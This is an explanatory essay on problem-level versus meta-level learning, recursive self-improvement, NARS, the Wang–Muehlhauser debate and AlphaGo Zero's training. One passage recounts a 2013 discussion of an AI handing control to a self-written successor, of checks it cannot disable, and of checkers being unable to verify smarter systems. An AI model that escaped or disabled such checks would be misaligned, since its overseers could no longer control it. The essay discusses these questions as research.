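# Improving at problems and improving at learning: whether AI can outperform humans without self-improvement beyond human comprehension

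## The two levels of improvement, and what it means to understand a solution

An AI system can improve in two ways. It can get better at particular problems, such as playing chess or translating a letter, while its way of learning stays the same. Or its way of learning can change so that it learns more from the same experience. Older worries about AI passing beyond human understanding mostly concern the second kind of improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its designs would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) take a calmer view in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*. They argue that machines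 can far outdo people at solving problems while people still understand, in principle, how those machines work. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as a way of learning and what counts as understanding.

### Two formulas

Most AI systems today are neural networks. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, scoring its errors with a formula called the loss function, and shifting every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent, and a setting called the step size (or learning rate) controls how large the shifts are.

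Write θ for what a system has learned so far, which for a neural network means its weights. Write U_φ for the learning procedure, where φ covers the choices that define it: the update rule, the loss function, the step size and so on. One round of learning is then

θ(t+1) = U_φ(θ(t), data)

As the counter t goes up, θ changes and φ stays the same. This is improvement at the problem level, which many writers call the object level. A system that improves only in this way is a fixed learner. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the usual case in machine learning, where people design the learning algorithm by hand and a model then trains from scratch on one task.

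The procedure can change too:

φ(k+1) = M(φ(k), history)

Here, at the meta level, k counts revisions of the procedure, the history is a record of how well learning went under earlier versions, and M is the rule that turns this record into a new version. When experience drives the revision and the system gets better at learning, researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Schaul and Schmidhuber's 2010 definition, quoted in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), requires that "the modified learner is better than the original learner at learning from additional experience".

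In practice the two formulas usually run as nested loops. The inner loop adjusts θ on the examples of one task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the outer loop as adjusting the settings over a whole set of tasks. Hospedales and colleagues note that an outer loop can choose the starting weights, various training settings and even the loss function, among other things. They also note that the inner loop depends on φ but cannot change it while running.

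### A worked example

Suppose a learner has a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. It starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 3), and gradient descent subtracts the step size times the slope from w. At w = 0 the slope is −6, so the first update gives 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the second update gives 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.08.

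We can add a meta-level rule that doubles the step size after every update that lowers the loss. The first update cut the loss from 9 to 5.76, so the step size goes from 0.1 to 0.2. The second update then gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 1.56 instead of 1.08.

The values of w (0.6, 1.08, 1.56) belong to the problem level, since they are the learner's successive answers. The step size, φ, belongs to the meta level and has moved from 0.1 to 0.2. The factor of two belongs to M, and nothing in the example changes it.

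| Update | w with the step size held at 0.1 | Step size under the doubling rule | w under the doubling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.2 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.4 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 0.8 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 1.6 | 2.62 |

The doubling rule works very well for four updates, but on the fifth the weight overshoots and the loss rises. The rule doesn't cover failures, so the step size stays at 1.6, and each later update multiplies the weight's distance from 3 by 2.2.

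One real rule of this type, the "bold driver" from the late 1980s, does have such a clause. It raises the step size by a tenth after a success and halves it after a failure. Clément and Steinerberger (2026) say in *Gradient descent with exponentially increasing stepsizes and restarts* that the rule performs quite well in practice, but that it has no theory behind it and there is no clear way to choose the two numbers.

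A less crude approach is to apply gradient descent to the step size itself. *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) does this by multiplying the last two slopes together. If both point the same way, the learner could have gone further, so the step size grows by an amount proportional to the product. In the example the product is 28.8, so with a multiplier of 0.001 the step size rises from 0.1 to 0.1288, and the second update lands at about 1.22.

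In one of their tests on a real network, ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.48% accuracy, and letting the step size adapt from the same start raised it to 88.35%. They then ran a fixed learner with the adaptive learner's final step size, 0.145, and it reached 88.81%. So the gain from a meta-level change can persist in a learner that never changes its procedure again, which makes it harder to tell which level produced a given result.

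### Something at the top stays fixed

A person also picked the multiplier of 0.001. Another rule can set it instead, and Chandra and colleagues built towers of optimisers in which each tunes the one below. Taller towers were much less sensitive to the number at the top, but somebody still has to supply it. Yom (2026) notes in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* that learning φ just replaces the search for θ with a search for φ, which raises the question of whether a meta-meta-learning algorithm should come next. Yom's design ends this regress by letting the agent's state shape how its weights change while keeping the underlying laws of motion fixed.

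Schmidhuber had tried to make a network improve its own way of learning. A fixed outside algorithm updates the weights of an ordinary network, but a self-referential network can change all of its own variables, so learning and learning to learn both happen inside the network. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, ran small networks of this type from random starting points. The networks modified themselves, and the experimenters' program gave more running time to the versions that earned more reward.

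On the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this method beat a baseline that made random changes of a fixed type. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had favoured good ways of self-modifying as well as good ways of balancing. They acknowledge that the experiments were tiny. The rule that allots running time never changed, and they leave open whether it still counts as a minimal meta-optimiser.

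So M stays fixed unless somebody, or the system itself, puts M up for change too. In that case whatever judges the changes to M is the new top rule, at least until it comes up for change as well. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has called a layer that does the optimising without undergoing it a protected level.)

Where the levels lie also depends on how one describes the system. Wang, Liu and Dougherty acknowledge that a function that counts as meta-learning in one design may count as object-level learning in another. Similarly, Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can imitate any self-referential network by storing in that memory everything the other network would rewrite.

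A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. One can say either that its learning procedure is fixed and includes the use of prompts, or that training has built a second learning procedure inside it. Both descriptions are workable, but anyone making an argument about the two levels has to choose one in advance. Otherwise they could assign any change to the problem level, and their claim that the way of learning stayed the same could never be refuted.

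### Self-modification, meta-learning and recursive self-improvement

People often use these terms as if they were interchangeable. Yampolskiy separates three levels, according to what the changes achieve.

The lowest level is self-modification, in which software changes its own code whether or not it gets better. His examples include computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing their underlying algorithm.

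He puts self-improvement above that. At this level, performance rises but the overall algorithm is unlikely to be replaced by a fundamentally more capable one. Programs that tune their parameters by simulated evolution belong here, and so does meta-learning, even though φ changes in the second formula. His reason is that one component optimises another, and returns soon diminish. His example is a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

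Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the highest level. The system improves its own ability to improve, and it could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one several times. Buying more memory does not qualify, though engineering a faster type of memory would. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) place virtually all current language models and the agents built on them at Yampolskiy's middle level, and hold that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one. They call the middle level "weak RSI"; Yampolskiy's term was "weak self-improvement". I think the older label is better, because the new one applies the word "recursive" to systems whose means of improvement may not have improved at all.

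*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matched comparison to test whether a gain is recursive. Two runs start from the same system with the same experience and budget, one using the old improvement procedure and the other using the revised one. The gain is recursive if each revised procedure produces a better system than the old one does, across several tasks, as scored by an evaluator that the procedure can neither read nor alter. A survey of self-improving robots in the same paper found no work that meets the paper's full definition.

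The doubling rule shows why the matching matters. Because its fourth update lowered the loss, the rule doubled the step size again. But with the previous step size of 0.4, the same update would have taken w to 2.94, which is closer to 3 than the 3.17 it reached. The answer improved even though the way of learning had become worse. Rising scores alone therefore do not establish that a system has improved at the meta level.

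"Recursive self-improvement" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Many people now use it for any automation of AI research, including agents that curate training data, tune settings and run experiments much as human researchers do. These agents don't need to understand how they themselves work, and they often improve a model other than their own.

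Yampolskiy's category of indirect recursive improvement covers something like this. It includes teams of humans and machines as well as several machines working together. He was reluctant to call the ordinary progress of computer science self-improvement, since the scientists themselves don't change. The difference matters for comprehension because agents that do research the human way will probably leave code and experiment logs that a person could read, at least in principle, while a system that edits its own running algorithm may leave no such record.

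### Four grades of understanding

"Nobody understands what the machine did" can mean several things, and an argument about human comprehension quickly goes wrong if it shifts between these meanings. Distinguishing four abilities helps avoid this.

One is predicting a solution before seeing it. A passenger who has taken the same bus for years can predict every turn, perhaps without knowing why the route runs that way.

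Another is checking that a solution works. A person who gave up on a sudoku can still check a friend's finished grid in a minute or two by looking for the numbers 1 to 9 in every row, column and box.

Explaining a solution means saying why it works. A baker who knows that yeast gives off gas and that dough traps it can explain why a loaf rises and why yesterday's loaf stayed flat in a cold kitchen.

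Reusing a solution means applying its idea to a new case. For example, someone might learn that hot water loosens the metal lid of a glass jar because metal expands more than glass. They reuse that idea if they later heat a seized nut to get it off a bolt.

A person can have one of these abilities without another. The bus passenger can predict without being able to explain, and the person with the sudoku can check the solution without having been able to predict it. The abilities also come in degrees. A person can check every cell of a sudoku, but checking a medicine takes a trial on many people and still leaves some doubt. To make a definite claim that people cannot understand a machine's solution, one has to say which ability they lack and whether they could gain it with a month of study.

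### Understanding the procedure, the network and the answer

Understanding a solution can mean understanding the learning algorithm, the network it produces, or a single answer from that network. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, and the example above works through it with school arithmetic. The trained network may contain billions of weights, and knowing the rule does not tell anyone what those weights jointly do. If the network's answer is a mathematical proof, a mathematician may be able to check every step without knowing how the network arrived at it.

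These three are nearly the same in the example with one weight, because the whole "network" is one number and that number is also its answer. The example therefore illustrates the two levels of improvement well, but it helps little in explaining what it means to understand a solution.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty make a similar concession about their own reasoning program, NARS. Working on a task changes NARS's memory, so knowing the program's design is not enough to predict accurately how it will process the next task. They promise to explain the general mechanism, but not to predict, or even explain, each result it produces.

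The learning procedure also may not stay short enough to write on one line. Kirsch and Schmidhuber warn that once learning algorithms are themselves learned, the learning becomes harder to interpret and monitor. A learned procedure could be as opaque as any other trained network.

### Three claims

The argument that machines may outperform people without a self-improvement beyond human comprehension combines three claims, which can be true or false separately.

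1. A fixed learning procedure is enough to beat humans at problems. The clean test is a system that passes human performance while φ stays the same. Cases where the decisive gain came from changes to φ count against the claim, and it makes no difference here whether the system made those changes or its engineers did.
2. The solutions of such a system can exceed human understanding. This is easy to satisfy if it only means that people could not have predicted the solution. It is a much stronger claim if people also cannot check, explain or reuse the solution after long study.
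3. Changes to the learning procedure do not exceed human understanding. This could hold because systems never make large changes of that type, or because they make them and people can still read the result. A machine-made learning procedure that outperformed the human-made ones, and that nobody could explain, would be a counterexample.

The reassurance depends almost entirely on the third claim. If the first two hold and the third fails, people would be unable to follow either the systems' answers or how the systems reach better ones.

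## The argument that machines can exceed humans at problems but not in their way of learning

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* was a reply to two critics, Braga and Logan, who had argued in 2017 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. AGI here means a machine with one general-purpose capacity for thought, rather than a program for one type of task. Wang, Liu and Dougherty thought that people could build such a machine, but they agreed with the critics that it would not bring a "singularity", the supposed point at which machines pass human intelligence and the future becomes incomprehensible to people. They thought machines could surpass people in what they know and do, while the machines' way of learning stays at roughly the human level.

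### Skill, and how fast it grows

Suppose that one score, S(t), could capture how well a system solves problems of every sort at time t. Wang, Liu and Dougherty grant that such a score would be hard to define, but they assume one for the sake of argument. They then decline to call it intelligence. A calculator does very well at arithmetic and never learns anything, so they reserve the word for S′(t), the rate at which the score rises. This gives them four types of system, with letters taken from the colours of the curves on their graph (blue, pink, green and red):

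- A B-type system has a score that never changes. Ordinary software belongs here.
- A P-type system improves towards a ceiling, so its rate of improvement falls towards zero. They put most machine learning in this group.
- A G-type system keeps improving at a steady rate, with no ceiling. They put their own program NARS here, along with many other AGI projects.
- An R-type system has a score and a rate that both grow exponentially. They do not think that anyone can build one.

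The table below compares the four types using made-up formulas: 50 for the B-type, 100(1 − e^(−t/5)) for the P-type, 10 + 5t for the G-type and e^(t/5) for the R-type.

| Time | B-type score | P-type score | G-type score | R-type score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 86 | 60 | 7 |
| 20 | 50 | 98 | 110 | 55 |
| 40 | 50 | 100 | 210 | 2,981 |

Each type leads in one row of the table, which fits their remark that any of the four can be the best problem solver at a given moment. In learning ability they rank the types B, P, G, R, from lowest to highest. This ranking must come from how the rate S′ behaves in the long run rather than from its value at a single moment, because at time 0 the P-type is gaining 20 points per unit of time, the G-type 5, and the R-type only 0.2.

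### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows. Step 5 is not in the paper.

1. Skill at problems and the way of learning are different things, and "intelligence" properly refers to the way of learning.
2. A system can go on gaining skill without limit while its way of learning stays as its designers specified it.
3. Nobody can build an AGI without a reasonably good understanding of how intelligence works in general.
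4. People will therefore still understand in principle how the system works, even when its skill is far above theirs.
5. (Supplied.) Some of the system's solutions may nevertheless be more than people can fully understand.
6. Only a system that kept raising its own ability to learn would pass beyond human comprehension, and there is no convincing evidence that such a system is possible.
7. So machines can outdo people at problems without a self-improvement that escapes human comprehension.

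Wang, Liu and Dougherty state definitely that AI can surpass humans at solving problems. They say computers already beat people in many domains, and an AGI could have a higher total score than any person. It would still lose at some tasks because it lacked the right sensors, body or experience.

They never explicitly say that solutions will exceed human understanding. They come closest when they admit that knowing NARS's design is not enough to predict how it will process a task. They also say that NARS can have intuitions, meaning beliefs whose source is too complicated or vague to recall. In their conclusion, they deny only that AGI would be "completely incomprehensible, unpredictable, and uncontrollable", so much of it could still be incomprehensible. The supplied step is therefore compatible with what they wrote, but attributing it to them goes beyond the text.

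According to the abstract, an AGI's behaviour will be understandable and predictable in principle. The qualification "in principle" matters because NARS chooses what to work on partly by chance, so an exact prediction would require the design and complete records of the system's experience and random choices. Someone with all of these could run a copy and watch what it did. This is a kind of prediction, but it takes about as much computing as the original run and does not explain why any solution works.

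They allow that AGI systems could be improved further after reaching the human level, "either by humans or by themselves". They do not accept that there is a further level with a fundamentally different mechanism of thought, saying that they have seen no solid evidence for one, though they cannot rule it out. They thus defend the claim that changes to the learning procedure stay within human understanding by expecting that no drastically better procedure exists, not by arguing that people could understand one if a machine found it.

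### Intelligence as adaptation

The first premise comes from a definition of intelligence that Wang has defended since the 1990s. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge when it has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has insufficient resources when it has such a procedure but cannot run it, usually for lack of time.

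Wang turns this into three requirements. The system has finite processing power and must manage it. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts the content of its inputs or tasks. Under these conditions no solution is guaranteed to be correct or optimal, and the system has to rely on past experience. Adaptation refers to the attempt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience still counts as adaptive even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse.

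Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be an ability that never changes, such as an animal's instinct or a sorting program. Even a flawless sorting program has no intelligence in his sense, because it does only what its designers had already worked out.

This definition also limits adaptation to the lifetime of a single system, which Wang, Liu and Dougherty support by analogy with people. They hold that human mental mechanisms are mostly innate and that an individual can adjust them only slowly and in limited ways. Evolution changes these mechanisms over many generations, but it is much slower and riskier, since a bad change is usually fatal to the individual that carries it. They therefore propose to call meta-level learning in a species "evolution" and to keep "intelligence" for what an individual learns at the problem level.

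The analogy with humans is weakest where a change does harm, because a programmer can copy a program, alter the copy, test it and delete it if it does worse. The self-modifying networks of Kirsch and Schmidhuber worked in much this way, with less running time going to versions that did worse. Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that some approaches to meta-learning take unrealistic amounts of time and memory, and they could make the same objection to trying many designs and keeping the best. Wang's definition strengthens this objection. If the environment is open, no set of tests covers what comes later, and a learning procedure that wins on the tests may fail badly on the first unfamiliar task. But engineers can often supply the extra computing power, and automated searches have already found learning rules that work. The human case is therefore weak evidence of how fast a machine's way of learning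 could change.

The proposed names don't settle the question either, since calling a machine's changes to its way of learning "evolution" would not make them slower or easier to follow. Wang distinguishes evolution from intelligence on the grounds that evolutionary changes arise independently of experience and selection then keeps some of them. A machine that studies the record of its own learning and revises its procedure accordingly doesn't fit this distinction. Its changes happen at the meta level, but they depend on its past experience and occur within its lifetime, which are his marks of intelligence.

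### A robin in NARS

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is Wang's attempt to build a program that fits this definition. Its way of learning stays fixed while its knowledge grows. It stores beliefs as relations between terms. If it stores the beliefs that robins are birds and that birds can fly, a deduction rule can use the shared term "bird" to combine them into a new belief, that robins can fly.

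No belief in NARS is simply true or false. Each carries two numbers. If w is the amount of evidence so far, w⁺ the part of it that is positive, and k a constant amount of evidence still to come, then Wang, Liu and Dougherty define the numbers in effect as

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Confidence rises as evidence accumulates but never reaches 1, so NARS never treats anything it has learned from experience as beyond revision.

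The deduction rule calculates the new belief's numbers from those of its premises. Suppose it gives "robins can fly" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. If k is 1, this equals four pieces of positive evidence, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. NARS then comes across five robins, one of which cannot fly. A revision rule pools evidence from separate sources, which makes eight positive pieces out of nine. The frequency falls to 8/9, or about 0.89, because NARS has learned that not quite all robins fly, and the confidence rises to 9/10 because the estimate now rests on more evidence.

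Other rules use different pairs of the same statements as premises. Induction treats "robins are birds" and "robins can fly" as some support for "birds can fly". Abduction treats "robins can fly" and "birds can fly" as some support for "robins are birds". These conclusions normally have lower confidence than deductive ones, because the premises provide only one piece of evidence for a conclusion that might well be false.

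In the notation introduced earlier, θ is the beliefs and their numbers, while φ includes the constant k, the rules for deduction, induction, abduction and revision, and the cycle that NARS repeats. In each cycle, NARS picks a concept at random, favouring those with high priority, and then picks a task and a belief within that concept. It applies whichever rule fits the pair, adjusts the priorities according to how useful the step was, and stores or reports the result. None of these steps rewrites a rule. Wang describes the meta level as "mostly built-in", with a few adjustable parameters, whereas beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience and stay open to revision.

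A designer who knows these rules can explain what any number in NARS's memory means and what kind of step could have changed it. Two copies of NARS with different experiences would hold different beliefs about robins, but the designer could explain both in the same way.

### What Wang and Muehlhauser disagreed about

Wang had already debated superintelligence with Luke Muehlhauser in April 2012. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute at the time, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety, and he wanted safety research to move faster than research on making AI more capable. Wang objected that this position rested on a speculative idea of AGI, and that nobody would ever build the kind Muehlhauser had in mind.

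Muehlhauser defined intelligence much more broadly than Wang did, as an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to get what it wants, by whatever mechanism. He used "AGI" to mean systems that match or exceed people at this in virtually all domains. He asked whether Wang really thought such systems were impossible, and whether humans were close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. Wang turned to goals and education in his next message and did not answer.

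In the 2018 paper, Wang and his colleagues suggest that intelligence, by which they mean the mechanism of learning, has an upper bound not much above the human level, but they put no ceiling on S(t), the score for solving problems. Muehlhauser had asked about achieving goals, which depends heavily on that score. Most of Wang and Muehlhauser's disagreement about whether superintelligence is possible disappears if we replace the word "intelligence" with each man's definition of it. Wang's G-type system would eventually be superintelligent in roughly Muehlhauser's sense.

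The two definitions disagree about AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment that fits its observations, favours the simpler ones, and chooses actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Muehlhauser counted AIXI-like systems as intelligent if someone could approximate them successfully. Wang told him that AIXI is not intelligent because it does not have to work with insufficient resources. An agent could therefore achieve its goals better than any person without being intelligent by Wang's definition.

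Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed about whether an advanced AGI would keep its final goals. Muehlhauser expected it to protect them, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal later if it still has that goal. He thought people could then predict outcomes without predicting every move. If a superintelligent machine's only goal were to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, we could be fairly confident that it would. Wang thought goals would shift with experience and the initial ones might not stay dominant. Even if the goals were fixed, he argued, the machine's behaviour would not be, since it also depends on knowledge and resources. Fixing all of these would make the machine predictable, but no more intelligent than an ordinary computer.

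So Wang expects AGI to remain comprehensible but was the less willing of the two to predict what it would do. These positions are consistent if comprehending AGI means knowing its general mechanism, though most people would probably hope for more from a promise that AGI will stay comprehensible.

### How much the definition decides

Wang writes that whether machines can be more intelligent than people depends on how intelligence is defined. If it means the set of problems a system can solve, such machines are, in his view, possible and perhaps inevitable. If it means a set of principles, he argues, then people who build AI must already understand those principles well enough to implement them, so the resulting systems stay comprehensible. Wang concedes that we cannot logically rule out beings that work on fundamentally different principles beyond our comprehension, but he would call them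 "artificial gods" and sees no use in discussing them.

The claim that there will be no superintelligence is therefore largely a decision about words. Classifying machines with an alien and superior way of learning as gods would not reassure someone who fears them. Wang also says that no working definition of AI is the correct one, and that researchers should choose a definition that is close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. Those criteria are sensible for a research project, but they don't show which machines are possible.

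The remaining factual claim is Wang, Liu and Dougherty's hypothesis that there is an upper bound near the human level. They support it mostly by criticizing the opposing view. They point out that evidence of exponential growth never concerns a single system that improves itself. They also reject the argument that there must be many levels of intelligence above people because there are animals below them. Both criticisms were reasonable in 2018, but they only weaken the case for many higher levels. Wang, Liu and Dougherty give no independent reason to think that the upper bound is near the human level.

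The bound also conflicts with their own measure. A machine that learned exactly as humans do, but a thousand times faster and with experience arriving a thousand times faster, would raise its score in one day as much as a person does in a thousand days. If intelligence is S′, this machine would be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, and an upper bound close to the human level would be false. They can keep the bound only by ignoring speed and comparing mechanisms, as they do when they say that "above human" should mean a completely different thinking mechanism.

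Defenders of this argument can fairly reply that speed makes no difference to comprehension, because people who understand a procedure still understand it when it runs faster. This is the most solid part of their argument, and it does not depend on any definition of intelligence. As long as the learning procedure stays the same, a rise in skill does not make it less familiar.

The premise that building an AGI requires understanding intelligence is weaker. Engineers who train a large neural network understand gradient descent, and they can get capable behaviour without a theory of how the trained network produces it. Wang, Liu and Dougherty would not accept this as a counterexample, since they place deep learning among the P-types and expect it never to lead to AGI. But their reassurance then covers only machines that, like NARS, are built from a theory of intelligence. Extending it to trained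 networks would take a separate argument that treats gradient descent as the understood mechanism.

### Learning better ways to solve problems

People learn facts, and they also learn how to learn. A student who discovers the value of changing one thing at a time in an experiment will learn more from later experiments. NARS could presumably hold this discovery as an ordinary belief, or as a skill composed from its basic operations. Wang's classification would put it at the problem level, but it would count as meta-learning under Schaul and Schmidhuber's definition because it improves later learning.

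The priorities in NARS raise the same difficulty. They are data that NARS adjusts from feedback, but they also determine which beliefs it combines next. A NARS system that had learned useful priorities would learn faster than a new one with the same rules.

A system can have the growth curve of an R-type without any change to its built-in procedure, which undermines the contrast between the G-type and the R-type. Suppose that a system's fixed rules let it acquire study methods, and that its score S grows at a rate proportional to what it already knows, so that S′ = aS for some constant a. Then S = S(0)e^(at), and the score and its rate both grow exponentially. With a at 0.1 per month, the score would double about every seven months.

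Growth like this probably wouldn't last long. Study methods probably have diminishing returns, since a learner is likely to find the most useful ones early. Wang also requires an intelligent system to have roughly constant processing power over any period, which ought to limit how much faster it can learn. If the curve did bend upwards for a while, Wang and his colleagues could still say that the built-in rules were the ones they had written and understood. They would only have to stop treating exponential growth as the sign of a system that people cannot understand.

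In a 2013 online discussion, one participant asked whether an AI could take off by accumulating knowledge about how to solve problems, without modifying itself. He hoped such a system would be easier to understand and therefore easier to develop safely. Another asked how this would differ from self-modification, since the AI would presumably write subroutines or separate programs that worked better than its old processes. The second participant added that the AI could even write an improved version of itself and hand over all its tasks.

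The proposer answered that a self-modifying AI could invent a new thinking algorithm and simply decide to trust it, whereas his system would first need sufficient justification. If the system's decision rule always chose the highest-rated option, and nothing could alter the ratings, the system could hand over control to a new program only if that program always made the choices the system itself rated highest.

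One critic objected that an AI which cannot learn to trust a process because it has worked well in the past gives up a large part of what makes learning useful. The proposer agreed, but suggested that the AI could still hand over control to a new program if it automatically checked the program and could not switch the checks off. He admitted that this idea was beginning to feel like a pipe dream. Another objection was that a checker can't really tell whether something smarter than itself is behaving correctly, so an AI checking a more capable program is in much the same position as a person checking a more capable AI.

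NARS could handle this better than the 2013 proposal did, because it could treat the new program's outputs as evidence, with a confidence that grows as they prove reliable but never reaches 1. The built-in rules would still determine how much weight each output got. How much this helps depends on how much of the learning still depends on those rules. If the new program would improve just as fast with every other belief in NARS frozen, then the learning has moved into that program, and understanding the rules that called it up would tell us very little about how it learns.

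### Data and code

Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that people often misunderstand recursive self-improvement as a program editing its own source code. Lisp and Prolog have long allowed programs to generate and modify code, and in other languages a programmer can get the same effects by changing data. They say the line between data and code is an implementation choice, not a theoretical boundary.

They are right, and their point is a good reply to anyone who thinks that editing source code is a special power. An agent that rewrites its own code, as some now do, has not necessarily done anything that a program with fixed code could not. But the same point weakens their own argument. If changes to data can achieve whatever changes to code can, then a system whose code never changes may still acquire a new way of learning, stored as data. The designer may therefore have specified the meta level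 without specifying how the system now learns.

The processor in an ordinary computer carries out a fixed set of instructions, and engineers know exactly what each one does. In that sense, people understand in principle how every program on it works, including an R-type program if someone managed to write one. Yet Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that an R-type system would reach a point where we could not understand how it works, so they must mean more by understanding than knowing what the processor's instructions do. By a stricter standard, though, it is not obvious that we could understand a G-type system either, since it may have built most of its methods itself.

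To avoid this problem, they could insist that NARS's fixed layer is much more informative than a processor's instruction set. Knowing that an instruction adds two numbers doesn't explain why a program adds them. Under NARS's revision rule, by contrast, the new frequency comes from pooling the evidence, which is a reason as well as a mechanism. If every method the system acquires consists of steps like this one, people could in principle trace the support for any of them, however skilled the system became.

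This defence is plausible for small cases like the robin, but it weakens as the number of steps grows. It fails for any part of the work that NARS passes to a program that doesn't keep its evidence in this form. Wang, Liu and Dougherty describe most of the human-like features they have produced in NARS as preliminary, and they report no version that is better than people across many domains. Nobody can yet examine the memory of such a system to see whether knowing its rules is enough to follow what it has learned.

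## How a system with a fixed learning procedure comes to beat its makers

Wang, Liu and Dougherty argue that a machine can keep gaining skill without changing the way people designed it to learn, but their own program, NARS, has not yet shown this at a superhuman level. The board game Go provides a better test. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and trained for three days by playing itself. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

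### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, with weights θ. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its training as a loop of four steps.

1. The network takes in a position and outputs two things: a list of probabilities p, with one entry for each possible move, and a number v, which estimates whether the player to move will win (near +1) or lose (near −1).
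2. A tree search looks ahead from that position. It follows 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each point in a line it picks the move with the best sum of two numbers, the average value found so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the network considers probable and smaller for moves that the search has already tried often. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for every move on the way there. The moves that the search tried most often get the highest probabilities in a new list, π.
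3. The program plays a move chosen from π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules of Go decide the winner. The program records the result as z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.
4. Gradient descent shifts θ so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The updated network then guides the next searches.

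After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network also plays 400 games against the best one so far. It must win more than 55% of them to take over generating the training games.

The loss function that gradient descent lowers in the fourth step is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction about who wins. The second multiplies each move's probability under the search by the logarithm of its probability under the network, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and c is a small constant (0.0001) that sets the size of the penalty for large weights. This penalty makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

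Suppose that a position has three possible moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and estimates v at 0.1. The search returns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The player to move goes on to win, so z is 1. The first term of the loss is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the second is about 1.14. If the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly, the second term would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value here. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the probability that the network gives the second move, and raises v for positions like this one.

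AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in its three days of training. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine, while AlphaGo Lee was spread over many. DeepMind then trained a second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.

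### Why the loop can pass human level

Learning by imitating human experts may limit how well a program can play. Silver and colleagues tested this by training a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but after less than a day of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating it.

AlphaGo Zero's training targets come from its own search and from the rules of Go. The search only has to be somewhat better than the network's first guess, and it usually is, because looking ahead can reveal that a natural-looking move loses a group of stones ten moves later. Training then teaches the network to use the result of 1,600 lines of lookahead as its first guess, and the next search starts from there. After 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when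 it used the search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

Nothing in this cycle depends on how well people play, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. It could stop for other reasons. The search relies on the network's own value estimates, and if these are badly wrong for some type of position, looking further ahead may produce more confident mistakes. The final score, which is determined by the rules and not by the network's predictions, corrects such errors, but only in positions that come up during training.

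### What people wrote and what changed

People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a way to score finished games. They built in the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or mirroring a position gives an equivalent one. They also adapted the network's design from image recognition and chose the loss function, the number of simulations and the 55% rule. In the notation used earlier, all of this belongs to φ.

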